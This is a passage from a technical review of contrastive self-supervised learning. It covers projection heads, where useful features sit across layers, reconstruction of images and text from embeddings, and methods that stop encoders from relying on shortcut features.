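*Understanding and Improving the Role of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning* (2022) found that the part of the representation in these ignored directions gave better classification than the head's output on every dataset except ImageNet. *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) concludes from a theoretical analysis that a good head should filter out information irrelevant to the contrastive objective. Without a head, the encoder has to do this filtering itself. *Towards Good Practices in Self-supervised Representation Learning* (2020) reconstructed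 images from features and found that features trained without a head had lost detail, as had features taken after the head.

In *Guillotine Regularization*, Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) studied removing final layers more generally. They attached linear probes to successive layers of a ResNet-50 with a three-layer head. For self-supervised methods, ImageNet accuracy was up to about 30 percentage points higher before the head than at its end. For a network trained with ImageNet labels, the final layer of the head gave the highest accuracy.

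The best layer to take features from depends on what the user needs. In computer-generated scenes, the rotation of an object was easiest to read from the fourth block of the SimCLR encoder, and the colour of the spotlight from the third. On real images, ImageNet accuracy was highest with features taken just before the projection head, but accuracy on a set of satellite images was highest with features taken after the head's first layer.

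If the head helps by absorbing a mismatch between the pairs and the later task, it should be unnecessary when the pairs match the task better. Bordes and colleagues tested this by training SimCLR with different images from the same ImageNet class as positives. ImageNet accuracy was then much higher at the end of the head than before it. They also paired images that another encoder had placed close together, which needs no labels, and this considerably narrowed the accuracy gap between the two points on several tasks.

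The team also trained a generative model to produce images from the vector at a given layer. Images generated from SimCLR's representation of a golden retriever still showed the breed, but those generated from the last layers of the head did not. When the positives came from the same class, even the images from the last layers showed the breed.

### Better features in the middle

In large image-text models, useful information can fade several layers before the output. In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.9-billion-parameter image encoder on billions of image-caption pairs, using a contrastive loss like CLIP's, and then on captioned videos. They froze the encoder and tested its layers separately on tasks such as detecting objects, estimating depth and answering questions about images.

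The encoder's intermediate layers matched or came close to AIMv2, a leading model trained by captioning, on language tasks, and DINOv2, a leading model trained on images without text, on spatial tasks. Performance on almost all of these tasks fell rapidly towards the end of the network. A language model given the final layer's features did very badly at locating a described object. Most of the tests trained substantial decoders on the frozen features, so the limits of linear probes alone can't explain the drop.

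To find out where the good features came from, the team tested object detection with a smaller model after each change to the standard CLIP recipe. Together, the changes raised the best layer's score by almost 10 points. The last layer's score stopped improving after the first change, which was to increase the image resolution gradually during training. A larger batch and a different optimiser with a higher learning rate both helped the model fit the contrastive loss, but neither improved detection.

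The last addition to the recipe was a non-contrastive loss that made the features of hidden image patches match those of the same patches when visible. But gradual resolution and stronger augmentation had improved the middle layers considerably before the team added this loss. The team interprets the last layers (six in the smaller model) as a decoder that assembles the single vector needed for matching and does not pass on the more general features.

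### Images rebuilt from patch vectors

Reconstructing the input tests for many facts about it at once. In *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders*, Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2025) froze three pretrained image encoders and trained a decoder for each to turn the encoder's output back into pixels. They compared the reconstructions with those of SD-VAE, a standard network trained specifically for reconstruction, using a score called rFID. It measures how much the overall statistics of the reconstructed images differ from those of the originals, so lower is better.

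| Encoder | How it learned | rFID |
|---|---|---|
| MAE | Filling in hidden parts of images | 0.16 |
| DINOv2 | Self-distillation (matching the output of a copy of itself) | 0.49 |
| SigLIP2 | Image-text contrast, captioning, self-distillation and masked prediction | 0.53 |
| SD-VAE | Reconstruction | 0.62 |

Only SigLIP2 had contrastive training, and it had other objectives too. The decoders also received every patch vector, not one pooled vector for the whole image. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels became 256 vectors of 768 numbers each, or 196,608 numbers in all, as many as the image itself contains. SD-VAE compresses the same image to 4,096 numbers, 48 times fewer. The result disproves the idea that encoders trained to recognise content must lose fine detail, but it does not show that a compact embedding keeps that detail.

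Individual images can also contain errors even when the overall statistics are good. *DINO-Tok* (2025), which presents a competing autoencoder, reports that this kind of reconstruction is substantially weaker on pixel-level measures. *DecQ* (2026) found cases where the version based on SigLIP2 kept the general impression of written text but got the text's colours wrong.

*Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to isolating the effect of contrastive training. It compares SigLIP, which was trained only by image-text contrast, with SigLIP2, which has the same architecture but a different training objective. The team trained the same kind of decoder on each encoder's patch vectors, and SigLIP2 gave significantly better reconstructions at all four image resolutions tested. The objective may not explain the whole difference,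 because the two encoders were trained on different subsets of the same data collection. The team also measured quality indirectly, by embedding each original and its reconstruction with a CLIP or SigLIP2 encoder and comparing the embeddings, which could miss small errors in the pixels.

A decoder can also supply plausible details that the encoder never recorded. In another experiment, Allakhverdov and colleagues found a single linear map that turned the features of greyscale photographs into features of colour ones. The decoder then produced convincing colours for grass, sky and skin. Greyscale photographs contain no colour, so the colours must have come from what the networks had learned about such objects.

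Failed reconstructions are just as hard to interpret. *Readout Representation* (2025) tried to reconstruct images from CLIP features by adjusting an image-generating network until its output had the same features as the original image. The results were unstable and often just a flat colour. The method probably caused this failure, rather than information missing from the features, since trained decoders could reconstruct images from another CLIP encoder's features.

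Much smaller outputs can still preserve a scene's general appearance. *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details* (2026) reconstructed images from four non-patch vectors produced by DINOv2. DINOv2 is not contrastive, so this shows that a few vectors can hold this information, but not that a contrastive encoder would keep it.

### Text rebuilt from a single vector

Most text encoders output one vector for a whole passage, which makes recovering the text a stricter test. In 2023, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues introduced Vec2Text in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*. A language model first guesses the text from its embedding. The program then embeds this guess with the same encoder, and a second model uses the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them to write a better guess. These last two steps repeat.

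Vec2Text was used to reconstruct 32-token passages from the embeddings of GTR-base, a contrastively trained search encoder whose embeddings have 768 numbers. The first reconstruction was never exactly right. After 50 rounds of correction, keeping several candidate texts at each round, 92% of the passages were exactly right. Someone who saw only the first reconstructions might have concluded that the embeddings did not contain the exact wording.

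The next table compares this result with later ones. The 2025 figures come from *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis, Li and colleagues, 2025), which repeated the experiments with the original decoders. The 2026 figures come from *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026).

| Encoder | Text | Exact matches | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 32 tokens | 92.0% | Morris and colleagues |
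| GTR-base | 32 tokens | 94.0% | Seputis and colleagues |
| OpenAI ada-002 | About 32 tokens | 60.9% | Morris and colleagues |
| OpenAI ada-002 | About 81 tokens | 8.0% | Morris and colleagues |
| OpenAI ada-002 | About 81 tokens | 8.1% | Seputis and colleagues |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 60–80 characters, general / health instructions | 24.5% / 47.4% | Elaasar and Lopes |
| Mistral mistral-embed | The same | 18.5% / 31.6% | Elaasar and Lopes |
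| GTR-base | The same | 11.1% / 14.8% | Elaasar and Lopes |

Moon and colleagues' ordinary language model reached 2.77 nats per token, and at that rate 32 tokens amount to about 128 bits. Picking a match from 1,024 candidates takes only 10 bits. GTR-base therefore keeps far more information than such a matching task requires, although some of the recovered wording comes from the decoder's knowledge of English.

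Because the rates depend on both the encoder and the decoder, GTR-base's drop from over 90% to between 11% and 15% does not mean that the encoder changed. Elaasar and Lopes used different texts and a decoder trained on longer passages, and they allowed at most five rounds of correction and one candidate at a time. The health instructions may have been easier because many use stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of".

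Seputis and colleagues found the same dependence by accident. The decoder that Morris and colleagues trained to recover 32-token passages from ada-002 embeddings was not public, so they used one trained for passages of up to 128 tokens. It recovered only 4.8% of the short passages exactly, compared with 60.9% for the original decoder. The same decoder recovered 36% of easy passwords and 4% of hard ones, so the embeddings kept some strings with little or no meaning.

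Their rounding test resembles the example of the wall colour stored as a billionth. Rounding GTR-base's embeddings to 8 bits per number did not change search quality on one collection of arguments, but it cut the overlap between recovered and original text from 59.1 to 19.0 on a 100-point scale. Much of the exact wording seems to lie in small differences that search does not need. A decoder trained on rounded embeddings might recover more of the wording.

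Faster methods that never query the encoder are also appearing. Xiao (2026), in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models*, recovered up to 81.3% of the tokens in 32-token texts by refining all the tokens in parallel. Token accuracy is a more lenient measure than exact matching, under which a text with 26 of its 32 tokens right scores zero.

### Kept by the network, not protected by the loss

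A small matching task does not require 128 bits about a passage, so the extra information must have other causes, one of which is the width of the vector. *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (2025) optimised one input vector at a time until a language model with 8 billion parameters could reproduce a given text of up to 1,568 tokens from it. An encoder does not produce its vectors that way, but the result shows that a single vector can hold much more information than the matching task requires.

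How much information an encoder keeps also depends on what it learned before contrastive training. GTR-base began as T5, which had already learned to fill in missing text, and contrastive training need not erase what T5 had learned. Architecture can also help preserve information. In a ResNet, residual connections add a layer's input to its output, so information passes through unless training cancels it. Jing and colleagues got fairly good representations without a trained head by applying the loss to only part of the representation, and Bordes and colleagues say this works mostly because of the residual connections.

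None of these causes guarantees that an encoder will keep a particular piece of information. In the two-digit experiments described earlier, accuracy on the small digit fell from about 98% to 20% when the other digit became larger, even though the network, its width and the loss stayed the same. Similarly, VSE++ lost its ability to match real photographs with captions once the training data contained numeric codes.

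An encoder can also gradually lose information about a feature when no other feature competes with it. Many training programs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Gradients restore the weights that help reduce the loss, but a weight that receives no gradient keeps shrinking. If the decay is 0.001% per step, such a weight loses 63% of its size in 100,000 steps. A detail that the encoder still keeps after one training run may therefore be gone after a longer run or further training on new data.

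### Checks before relying on an encoder

The most direct way to check what an encoder keeps is to probe for each known factor separately, at the layer that will be used. An average over many tasks can hide the loss of one factor, and results from one layer may not carry over to another. For example, when Bordes and colleagues varied SimCLR's temperature, ImageNet accuracy after the projection head changed significantly, while accuracy before it stayed almost constant. An untrained network provides a baseline, and a small nonlinear probe helps to show whether a factor is missing or just hard to extract. The factors should also vary independently in the test images, because if every cow stands on grass, a probe for cows may be detecting the grass.

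A probe can show that a cue is present in the representation, but not that the encoder relies on it when matching. To test for reliance, one can remove the cue at test time, as Bleeker and colleagues did with their numeric codes, or swap it between items. If swapping the watermarks on two photographs changes their nearest neighbours, the encoder relies on the watermarks.

In a simple test of this kind, Bolya and colleagues mirrored photographs containing text and measured how often several models found the right captions. Accuracy fell from 72.3% to 67.8% for InternVL-C, another image-text model, but only from 78.8% to 78.7% for their own largest model, whose training included flipped images. That model's matching hardly depends on which way the text runs, although its features may still encode the direction.

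An unusually fast drop in the loss is also a warning sign of a shortcut, as when MoCo matched pairs almost perfectly and when language models relied on position. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the SimCLR settings with the highest matching accuracy (92.1%) reached only 57.0% accuracy on ImageNet, while the best settings reached 64.4%.

Calculating the lowest loss an encoder could reach using only the suspected cue is a useful check. In the earlier example of ten equally common scanners, that loss is about 4.6 nats with 1,024 candidates, so a much lower loss means that the encoder also uses something else. If the cue could explain the whole drop, as a watermark unique to each scan could, a short training run without the cue is more informative than this calculation. If the loss then falls more slowly and the probes for the wanted factors improve, the cue was probably a shortcut.

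## Safeguards that change the discrimination task

Once a check has exposed a shortcut, engineers can change the matching task so that the model can no longer use the shortcut to identify the positive. They can alter the views, choose different negatives or change how the loss compares examples. Some of these changes remove features that later tasks need, and some work only if the engineers already know which cue to block.

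### Removing a cue from the views

Random augmentation reduces the information two views share about a cue, even when it changes only some of the views. Suppose each photograph has one of four equally common colour casts, so its two views share 2 bits about the cast. If augmentation independently replaces each view's cast with a random one of the four half of the time, the views share only 0.12 bits.

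Choosing an augmentation to remove a cue requires knowing about the cue first. SimCLR's colour distortion keeps the model from relying on colour histograms, but it would not have removed the batch statistics that let MoCo solve the task without learning useful features. The augmentation also affects every later task, including tasks that need the erased feature. For example, colour can matter a lot for telling two species of flower apart, though it matters little for telling a dog from a car.

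Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, measured this effect for rotation. They trained MoCo on 100 ImageNet classes, then trained a linear classifier to identify which of four rotations an image had. The classifier was 61.1% accurate when MoCo had trained without rotated views and 43.3% accurate when it had trained with them. Object recognition accuracy also fell, from 81.0% to 79.4%. In another run, both views of an image always had the same rotation, so MoCo could use the angle, which carried up to 2 bits of information, to tell images apart. The classifier still identified the angle with only 45.5% accuracy.

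Their alternative trains several embedding spaces on top of one encoder. Suppose the augmentations are rotation and colour distortion. For each anchor view, the program makes three more views of the same photograph. One has a new rotation and new colours, one keeps the anchor's rotation but has new colours, and one keeps the anchor's colours but has a new rotation. Three projection heads then solve three matching tasks:

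- In the fully invariant space, the positive is the view in which both rotation and colours are new.
- In the rotation-sensitive space, the positive is the view with the anchor's rotation, and the other two views of the photograph are negatives. Only rotation reliably separates them from the positive, so the shared encoder has to keep it.
- The colour-sensitive space does the same for colour.

With rotation as the augmentation, this method identified the angle with 65.2% accuracy and objects with 80.2%. On tasks that do not directly test for the augmentation, the benefit was mostly small when every method used the same augmentations. The last two rows of the next table show results from joining the outputs of several heads, which gives the classifier more numbers as input.

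| Method | 100 ImageNet classes | 1,010 species | Flowers (10 examples per class) | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 77.9% | 39.5% | 81.1% | 47.4% |
| Separate spaces | 78.5% | 41.7% | 81.4% | 45.4% |
| MoCo, several heads joined | 80.8% | 43.4% | 80.5% | 48.3% |
| Separate spaces, heads joined | 82.2% | 45.9% | 81.9% | 48.0% |

The flower results only weakly support the colour argument, because the gain was not specific to colour. Adding the colour-sensitive head to the fully invariant one raised accuracy on flowers from 77.6% to 79.5%, but adding the rotation-sensitive head instead raised it to 80.0%, and a texture-sensitive head raised it to 80.5%.

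Separate spaces also partly restore the shortcut that augmentation removed. In the colour-sensitive space, the positive has the anchor's colours and the negatives usually do not, so colour alone may be enough to identify the positive. The fully invariant space still requires other features, and the shared encoder has to supply features for both spaces.

*Seasonal Contrast* (2021) applies the same idea to satellite images, to keep both what changes over time and what stays the same. *Leave-One-EquiVariant* (2024) applies it to music, with one head for each augmentation of interest. *Amortised Invariance Learning for Contrastive Self-Supervision* (2023) uses a single network with an on-off switch for each augmentation, and trains it on 26 combinations. All of these methods need a list of the relevant augmentations in advance.

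### What overlapping views add

*An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2025) argues that, besides removing cues, augmentation can draw together images of the same class. Aggressive cropping can reduce photographs of two different cars to nearly identical pictures of a tyre. Training pulls each tyre crop towards the other views of its own car, so it also draws the two cars together. Chains of such overlaps can bring a whole class together, provided that views of different classes, such as cars and pens, stay distinct. Augmentation must therefore be strong enough to create these chains but not so strong that it links different classes.

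They also prove that an encoder with perfect alignment and uniformity may classify no better than chance if the positive pairs are badly chosen. Without overlap, for instance, an encoder could scatter the photographs over the sphere at random, so that neighbouring photographs would have nothing in common.

The proposition that an optimal encoder may suppress any given feature rests on the opposite assumption, that augmentation never makes two different items look the same. If each photograph had a unique watermark that survived every crop, this assumption would be true, because even crops of identical tyres would carry different marks. The watermark would therefore do harm in two ways, by letting the encoder solve the matching task from the mark alone and by breaking the chains of similar-looking crops that link images of the same class.

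### Temperature and hard negatives

Engineers can also make matching harder without identifying a specific cue. Training that concentrates on hard negatives should favour features that the encoder does not yet use. Lowering the temperature puts more weight on the hard negatives within each batch. Another method samples harder negatives more often, with a parameter β that controls how strongly sampling favours them.

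Robinson and colleagues varied the temperature and β on Trifeature, a dataset of synthetic images with ten colours, ten shapes and ten textures. Linear classifiers predicted colour well but shape and texture badly when the temperature was high or β was low, and the reverse when the temperature was low or β was high. Similarly, on photographs with pasted digits, making the matching task harder improved recognition of the objects but worsened recognition of the digits.

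Their second proposition explains why an encoder can represent the easy feature less well. If every candidate set contains only items that share the anchor's value of some feature, such as colour, then any encoder that minimises the loss with unlimited negatives suppresses that feature completely.

The encoder does not keep colour as extra information because recording a feature that all the candidates share takes up space in the embedding that could separate them. For example, suppose an anchor has one positive and three negatives, all red. If the embeddings ignore colour and place different items at right angles, the loss at temperature 0.5 is 0.341. If half of each embedding's squared length records colour, that half is the same for all four candidates, so the negatives' cosines with the anchor rise from 0 to 0.5 and the loss rises to 0.744.

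The proof applies Wang and Isola's theorem to each colour separately. Among items of one colour, the loss is lowest when the two views of each item have the same embedding and the embeddings of all the items cover the sphere evenly. Red and blue items then have the same distribution of embeddings, so colour cannot be inferred from an embedding. The proof requires the remaining features to be varied enough to fill the sphere on their own. It also assumes that the candidates match exactly in colour, whereas a low temperature only shifts weight towards similar candidates. It does not address what information remains before the projection head.

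The trade-off is not inevitable in practice. Zhang, Lan and colleagues (*Learning the Unlearned*, 2024) also trained SimCLR on Trifeature at several temperatures, and on CIFAR-10 photographs with a handwritten digit added to the three colour channels as a fourth.

| Feature read by a linear classifier | Temperature 0.1 | Temperature 0.25 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trifeature colour | 100% | 100% | 100% |
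| Trifeature texture | 91% | 99% | 92% |
| Trifeature shape | 66% | 81% | 44% |
| Photographed object | 29% | 10% | 10% |
| Digit in the fourth channel | 98% | 99% | 99% |

Colour stayed at 100% at every temperature, and shape did best at the middle one. Lowering the temperature preserved slightly more information about the photographed object, but most of it was still missing. Temperature is easy to tune, but tuning it does not reliably prevent information loss, and the best value depends on which feature one wants to preserve.

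### False negatives

A false negative is an item that the loss pushes away from the anchor even though the designer wants them close together, such as another photograph of the same kind of dog. If there are K equally common classes, a random negative has a 1/K chance of belonging to the anchor's class. On average, 1,023 random negatives therefore include about 100 false negatives with ten classes and about one with 1,000.

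Hard negatives make the problem of false negatives worse, because items of the same class tend to be the most similar. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and negatives have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the anchor if they belong to its class and 0 otherwise. The false negatives, which are those from the anchor's class, receive 23% of the total push at temperature 0.5 and 94% at temperature 0.1.

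Chuang, Robinson and colleagues proposed a correction in *Debiased Contrastive Learning* (2020). Random negatives are a mixture of true and false ones. If a fraction π of all items belongs to the anchor's class, and A stands for an average of e^(s/τ), then

$$A_{\text{true}}=\frac{A_{\text{random}}-\pi\,A_{\text{same class}}}{1-\pi}$$

The corrected loss uses this estimate for the negatives. In the ten-class example at temperature 0.5, A_random is 1.17 and A_same class is 2.72, so the formula gives 1, the right value for negatives whose cosine similarity is 0.

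Without labels, though, no one can measure the same-class average, so the method substitutes additional views of the anchor. Those views are usually closer to the anchor than other members of its class are. If their cosine similarity to the anchor is 1, the estimate drops to 0.48, and the loss pushes true negatives away too weakly. The user also has to choose π, which means deciding what counts as a class.

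Debiasing is at best an indirect safeguard against shortcuts. If each image has a unique watermark, the model can use it to separate any two images. Debiasing weakens the reward for separating two dogs of the same breed, but the model is still rewarded for using the watermark to separate a dog from a car.

### Larger batches

A larger batch can include negatives that share the positive's shortcut code, but each extra bit in the code doubles the batch size needed. With a 20-bit code, a batch needs about a million negatives before one is expected to match. A designer who knows the code can instead put a negative with the same code as the positive in every candidate set, however small.

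The number of false negatives, by contrast, grows in proportion to the batch size. Larger batches had helped only a little on ordinary photographs, and they helped even less when Chen and colleagues gave SimCLR a deeper projection head. ImageNet accuracy was 71.0% with batches of 512 and 71.3% with 2,048.

### Implicit feature modification

Robinson and colleagues wanted encoders to learn neglected features without losing the ones they already used. Removing shape or texture from a photograph is hard, so their method, implicit feature modification, instead moves each embedding in the direction that most increases the loss.

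The derivation is short. Let z be the anchor's embedding, s⁺ its cosine with the positive, and s_j its cosine with the j-th negative. The loss rises when s⁺ falls or s_j rises. Suppose each candidate's embedding may move by a distance of at most ε. Moving a negative by δ changes its dot product with the anchor by z·δ. Since z has length one, this change is at most ε, and it reaches ε when δ = εz. The worst move for the positive is −εz. The worst-case loss is therefore

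$$\ell_\varepsilon=-\log\frac{e^{(s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau}}{e^{(s^+-\varepsilon)/\tau}+\sum_j e^{(s_j+\varepsilon)/\tau}}=\log\Big(1+e^{2\varepsilon/\tau}\sum_j e^{(s_j-s^+)/\tau}\Big)$$

Training minimises the average of the worst-case loss and the ordinary one. With one positive at cosine 1, three negatives at cosine 0, a temperature of 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the ordinary loss is 0.341, the worst-case loss is 0.474, and their average is 0.407. The softmax error is 0.38 under the worst-case loss, compared with 0.29 under the ordinary one, so the gradient fades later. The method takes two extra lines of code and adds no measurable computation.

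In the second form of the equation, the shift has the same effect as multiplying the number of negatives by e^(2ε/τ), which is about 1.5 in the example and 7.4 at temperature 0.1. With unlimited negatives, the shift only adds a constant 2ε/τ to the loss. This does not change which encoders are best, so an encoder that suppresses a feature can still be optimal. Any benefit has to come from finite batches or from the path that training takes.

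The safeguard helped in experiments. On Trifeature, with ε = 0.1, linear classifiers predicted colour, shape and texture more accurately at all three temperatures tested. On photographs with pasted digits, object recognition improved slightly and digit recognition did not get worse.

| Task | Ordinary loss | With implicit feature modification |
|---|---|---|
| STL-10, accuracy | 92.4% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 91.8% | 92.4% |
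| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 69.0% | 70.3% |
| 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy | 80.4% | 81.1% |
| Lung function (volume exhaled in one second), R² | 0.566 | 0.615 |

The gains on natural photographs are around one percentage point or less. Either ordinary augmentation had already blocked the worst shortcuts in these datasets, or the method recovers only a small part of what is missing. The largest gain was in using the encoder's features from chest scans of 9,180 people to predict how much air a person could breathe out in one second. On the same scans, accuracy in grading breathlessness rose from 50.4% to 50.6% at best.

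Robinson and colleagues warn that the method is not suited to removing pixel-level shortcuts, because it does not change the input. Lens fringes are one such shortcut. The method also gives no direct way to tell which features it has modified. When researchers added numeric codes to captions, accuracy fell, and the method recovered part of the loss for CLIP but none for a model trained from scratch.

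### Negatives that share the learned feature

Speech researchers who draw negatives from the anchor's own speaker match candidates on a known cue. Zhang, Lan and colleagues use the encoder itself to find unknown cues to match on. They train an encoder as usual and cluster its representations. If the encoder relies on colour, each cluster should contain items of similar colour. They then train a new encoder using only negatives from the anchor's cluster, so that colour no longer helps, and repeat the process. By Robinson's second proposition, each new encoder may lose the feature that its negatives share, so the final representation joins the outputs of all the encoders.

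The comparison included implicit feature modification and a method that varies the temperature during training. It also included feature dropout, which perturbs the input images to disrupt whatever features the encoder uses.

| Method | Trifeature shape | Trifeature colour | Photographed object | Digit in the fourth channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 81% | 100% | 29% | 98% |
| Varying temperature | 93% | 100% | 9% | 99% |
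| Implicit feature modification | 99% | 100% | 11% | 99% |
| Feature dropout | 75% | 78% | 78% | 86% |
| Clustered negatives, three encoders | 100% | 100% | 87% | 99% |

Implicit feature modification nearly solved the shape problem, but when the digit was present, its accuracy on the photographed object was about chance, lower than plain SimCLR's. Feature dropout recovered the photographed object but reduced accuracy on colour and the digit. Only clustered negatives recovered the neglected features while keeping the easy ones.

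The method also trained three encoders for 200 epochs each, whereas SimCLR trained one encoder for 200 epochs. The extra computation alone probably does not explain the jump from 29% to 87%, because additional encoders with the same bias would also represent little of the photograph. A run with only two clusters per stage supports this, since successive encoders continued to represent little of the photograph until stage 5, when the new encoder abruptly switched to representing it and represented the digit less well.

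A long code would defeat this method. Dividing the data into five clusters removes at most 2.3 bits of the information a cue provides for telling candidates apart. Each final group must also be large enough to fill a batch. With ImageNet's 1.28 million images and batches of 1,024, that allows about 1,250 groups, which would remove at most 10.3 bits over all stages together. A 20-bit watermark would still have about 10 bits left, enough for an ideal comparison to find the right candidate among 1,024 about 63% of the time.

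The team also fine-tuned CLIP in this way on 12 million image-caption pairs. Overall accuracy on the benchmark built from CLIP-blind pairs rose from 20.0% to 32.6%, but accuracy on differences of orientation fell from 26.7% to 6.7% (from four of 15 pairs to one). The baseline was the original CLIP, so some of the gain may come from the additional training rather than the choice of negatives.

### Matching captions in an audio model

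Negatives may have to match the positive example closely for the loss to reward encoding a particular feature. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026) describes an audio model whose accuracy at recognising spoken keywords rose from 13.3% to 89.4% after a large amount of speech was added to its training data, while its accuracy at recognising emotion fell from 34.8% to 21.1%. The model could tell the new clips apart by their words, so the loss gave little reward for encoding tone of voice.

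Further training on 29,428 clips whose captions mentioned emotions or vocal sounds such as laughter left emotion accuracy at 21.0%. The model can match a caption such as "a man yelling, ducks nearby" to its clip from the ducks alone. Training on 7,442 recordings of actors speaking the same 12 sentences with different emotions raised emotion accuracy to 50.8%, and keyword accuracy fell only to 84.5%. But the emotion test also uses actors speaking fixed sentences, so part of this gain may come from the similarity between the two datasets.

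Two experiments changed the matching task but kept the same 29,428 clips. Grouping clips with similar scenes into the same batch made the captions harder to tell apart but did not improve emotion accuracy, which was 22.2%, compared with 23.1% for random batches. Small differences between the scenes were apparently still enough to match clips to captions. Replacing the 25,392 different captions with 16 that described only the speaker's tone raised emotion accuracy from 22.1% to 31.0%, averaged over three runs, and lowered keyword accuracy from 93.0% to 90.3%. On less scripted speech, emotion accuracy rose only from 20.4% to 22.3%.

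This experiment tested the neglected feature directly, so it is more informative than an average over benchmarks. However, it does not isolate the effect of the negatives, because the new captions no longer mentioned the scene and emotion was almost the only thing a clip and its caption shared.

### Negatives written by a language model

For search, a language model can also produce matched negatives by writing passages that resemble the right answer but don't answer the query. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found that this creates a new shortcut, because the encoder can detect machine-written text and push it away from the query regardless of its relevance.

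One study trained a search encoder on four collections and scored, from 0 to 100, how well it ranked relevant documents among its top ten results. With 15 real negatives per query, the score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, was 56.75. Adding three machine-written negatives lowered it to 53.16. Using only machine-written negatives reduced it to zero, probably because learning to tell real text from machine-written text does not help rank a collection in which every document is real.

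The training record supports this explanation. Machine-written negatives initially received about as much softmax weight as real ones, but their weight later dropped more than a thousandfold, while the real negatives stayed hard. About 24% of the machine-written passages also fell into clusters containing only machine-written passages.

To remedy this, the team changed both how the negatives are generated and the training loss. The language model first lists the conditions that a correct answer must meet, then writes a passage that violates one of them, imitating the style of real documents. An added loss term spreads out the machine-written negatives' similarities to the query and keeps their total softmax weight close to their share of the candidates. This makes it harder to tell from a passage's similarity to the query whether a machine wrote it.

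With both the added loss term and the guided writing, the TriviaQA score rose to 59.02, compared with 57.61 without the loss term and 57.11 without the guided writing. The team also measured the shortcut. Only 3% of the new passages fell into clusters of their own. Early in training, a machine-written negative had 0.8 times the weight of a real one, compared with 0.008 times when the team mixed in ordinary machine-written negatives. The loss term directly rewards balanced weights, so the weight ratio is weaker evidence than the clusters and the search scores.

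### Reweighting by similarity alone

Other recent work changes the weight of hard negatives without testing for shortcuts in this way. In *When Softmax Fails at the Top*, Erol, Evren and colleagues (2026) note that the softmax corresponds to a statistical model that adds random noise with no upper limit to each candidate's score. But cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, and they found that the highest similarities among negatives often follow the pattern expected near such a limit. Their loss combines the usual similarity with a term based on how far each candidate's similarity is below the maximum, giving that term more weight when an anchor's negatives cluster near the maximum.

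The reported gains from reweighting negatives are consistent across five image benchmarks and sentence embeddings, all tested with frozen features. Those scores do not measure whether the encoder relied less on shortcuts. The weights depend only on similarity to the anchor, so if the encoder already uses a watermark to place every negative far from the anchor, there are no hard negatives to reweight.

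## Safeguards that add or replace an objective

A second objective can keep rewarding detail even when the encoder can solve the matching task from a watermark alone. If the network also has to predict the image, keeping only the watermark still leads to large errors on the rest of the image.

### What a prediction loss rewards

The simplest version adds an autoencoder, in which a decoder rebuilds the image from the encoder's output and the loss measures the difference from the original. Suppose a watermark covers a ninth of each image, and every pixel varies equally from one image to the next. If the encoder keeps only the watermark, the decoder can rebuild that ninth but can do no better than guess the average for the other pixels, so eight-ninths of the squared error remains. In the earlier example, keeping only the 20-bit watermark removed almost all of the contrastive loss.

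Li, Fan and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing Feature Suppression in Unsupervised Visual Representations*, combined the two losses in a method called predictive contrastive learning:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_c+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_p,\qquad \mathcal{L}_p=\lVert D(E(M(x)))-x\rVert$$

Here ℒ_c is the contrastive loss, M hides a few rectangles of the image x, E is the encoder and D is the decoder, which has to restore the whole image. Filling in hidden regions is called inpainting. The gradient of the total loss is the gradient of ℒ_c plus λ times the gradient of ℒ_p. As the encoder solves the matching task, the first term shrinks, but the second still trains it to keep any detail that improves the reconstruction. This is consistent with the earlier finding that random bits hardly harmed a variational autoencoder. Latent target decoding, which Bleeker and colleagues tried as a remedy, applies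 the same idea to captions.

### Prediction has to come first

The main test used handwritten digits over background photographs. The team trained each network, froze it, and then trained linear classifiers to identify the digit and the background object, each from ten classes. The combined method used MoCo for its contrastive part. The comparisons with other prediction tasks come from the paper's 2020 preprint.

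| Training objective | Digit | Background |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo | 15.7% | 48.5% |
| Inpainting only | 84.7% | 35.0% |
| MoCo and inpainting | 88.3% | 46.5% |
| MoCo and inpainting, both from the start | 24.9% | 47.8% |
| MoCo and a plain autoencoder | 65.6% | 42.9% |
| MoCo and a jigsaw puzzle | 16.1% | 47.7% |
| Labels for both | 93.0% | 54.5% |

Adding inpainting raised digit accuracy by more than 70 points and lowered background accuracy by 2 points. Hiding rectangles does not explain the gain, because MoCo reached only 15.2% on digits when the team used the same masking as an augmentation. The jigsaw result supports the idea that the network has to predict the input itself, since a network can reorder shuffled tiles using the background alone, without encoding the digit.

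The combined method worked only when the network trained on inpainting alone for the first 30 of its 200 epochs. When both losses applied from the start, digit accuracy was 24.9%. This weakens the team's claim that a prediction loss pushes a network out of solutions that ignore a feature, because the network learned little about the digits even though the prediction loss was present throughout that run. Prediction seems better at keeping a feature the network has already learned than at recovering one the contrastive loss has suppressed.

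The weight λ matters too. The next table comes from the same dataset, with the inpainting phase first.

| λ | Digit | Background |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.7% | 48.5% |
| 1 | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| 5 | 69.8% | 47.5% |
| 10 | 88.3% | 47.2% |
| 100 | 88.1% | 47.0% |
| 1,000 | 85.0% | 40.5% |

Any weight from 10 to 100 worked about equally well. This range does not carry over to other systems, because the size of the reconstruction error depends on the number of pixels and the scale of their values.

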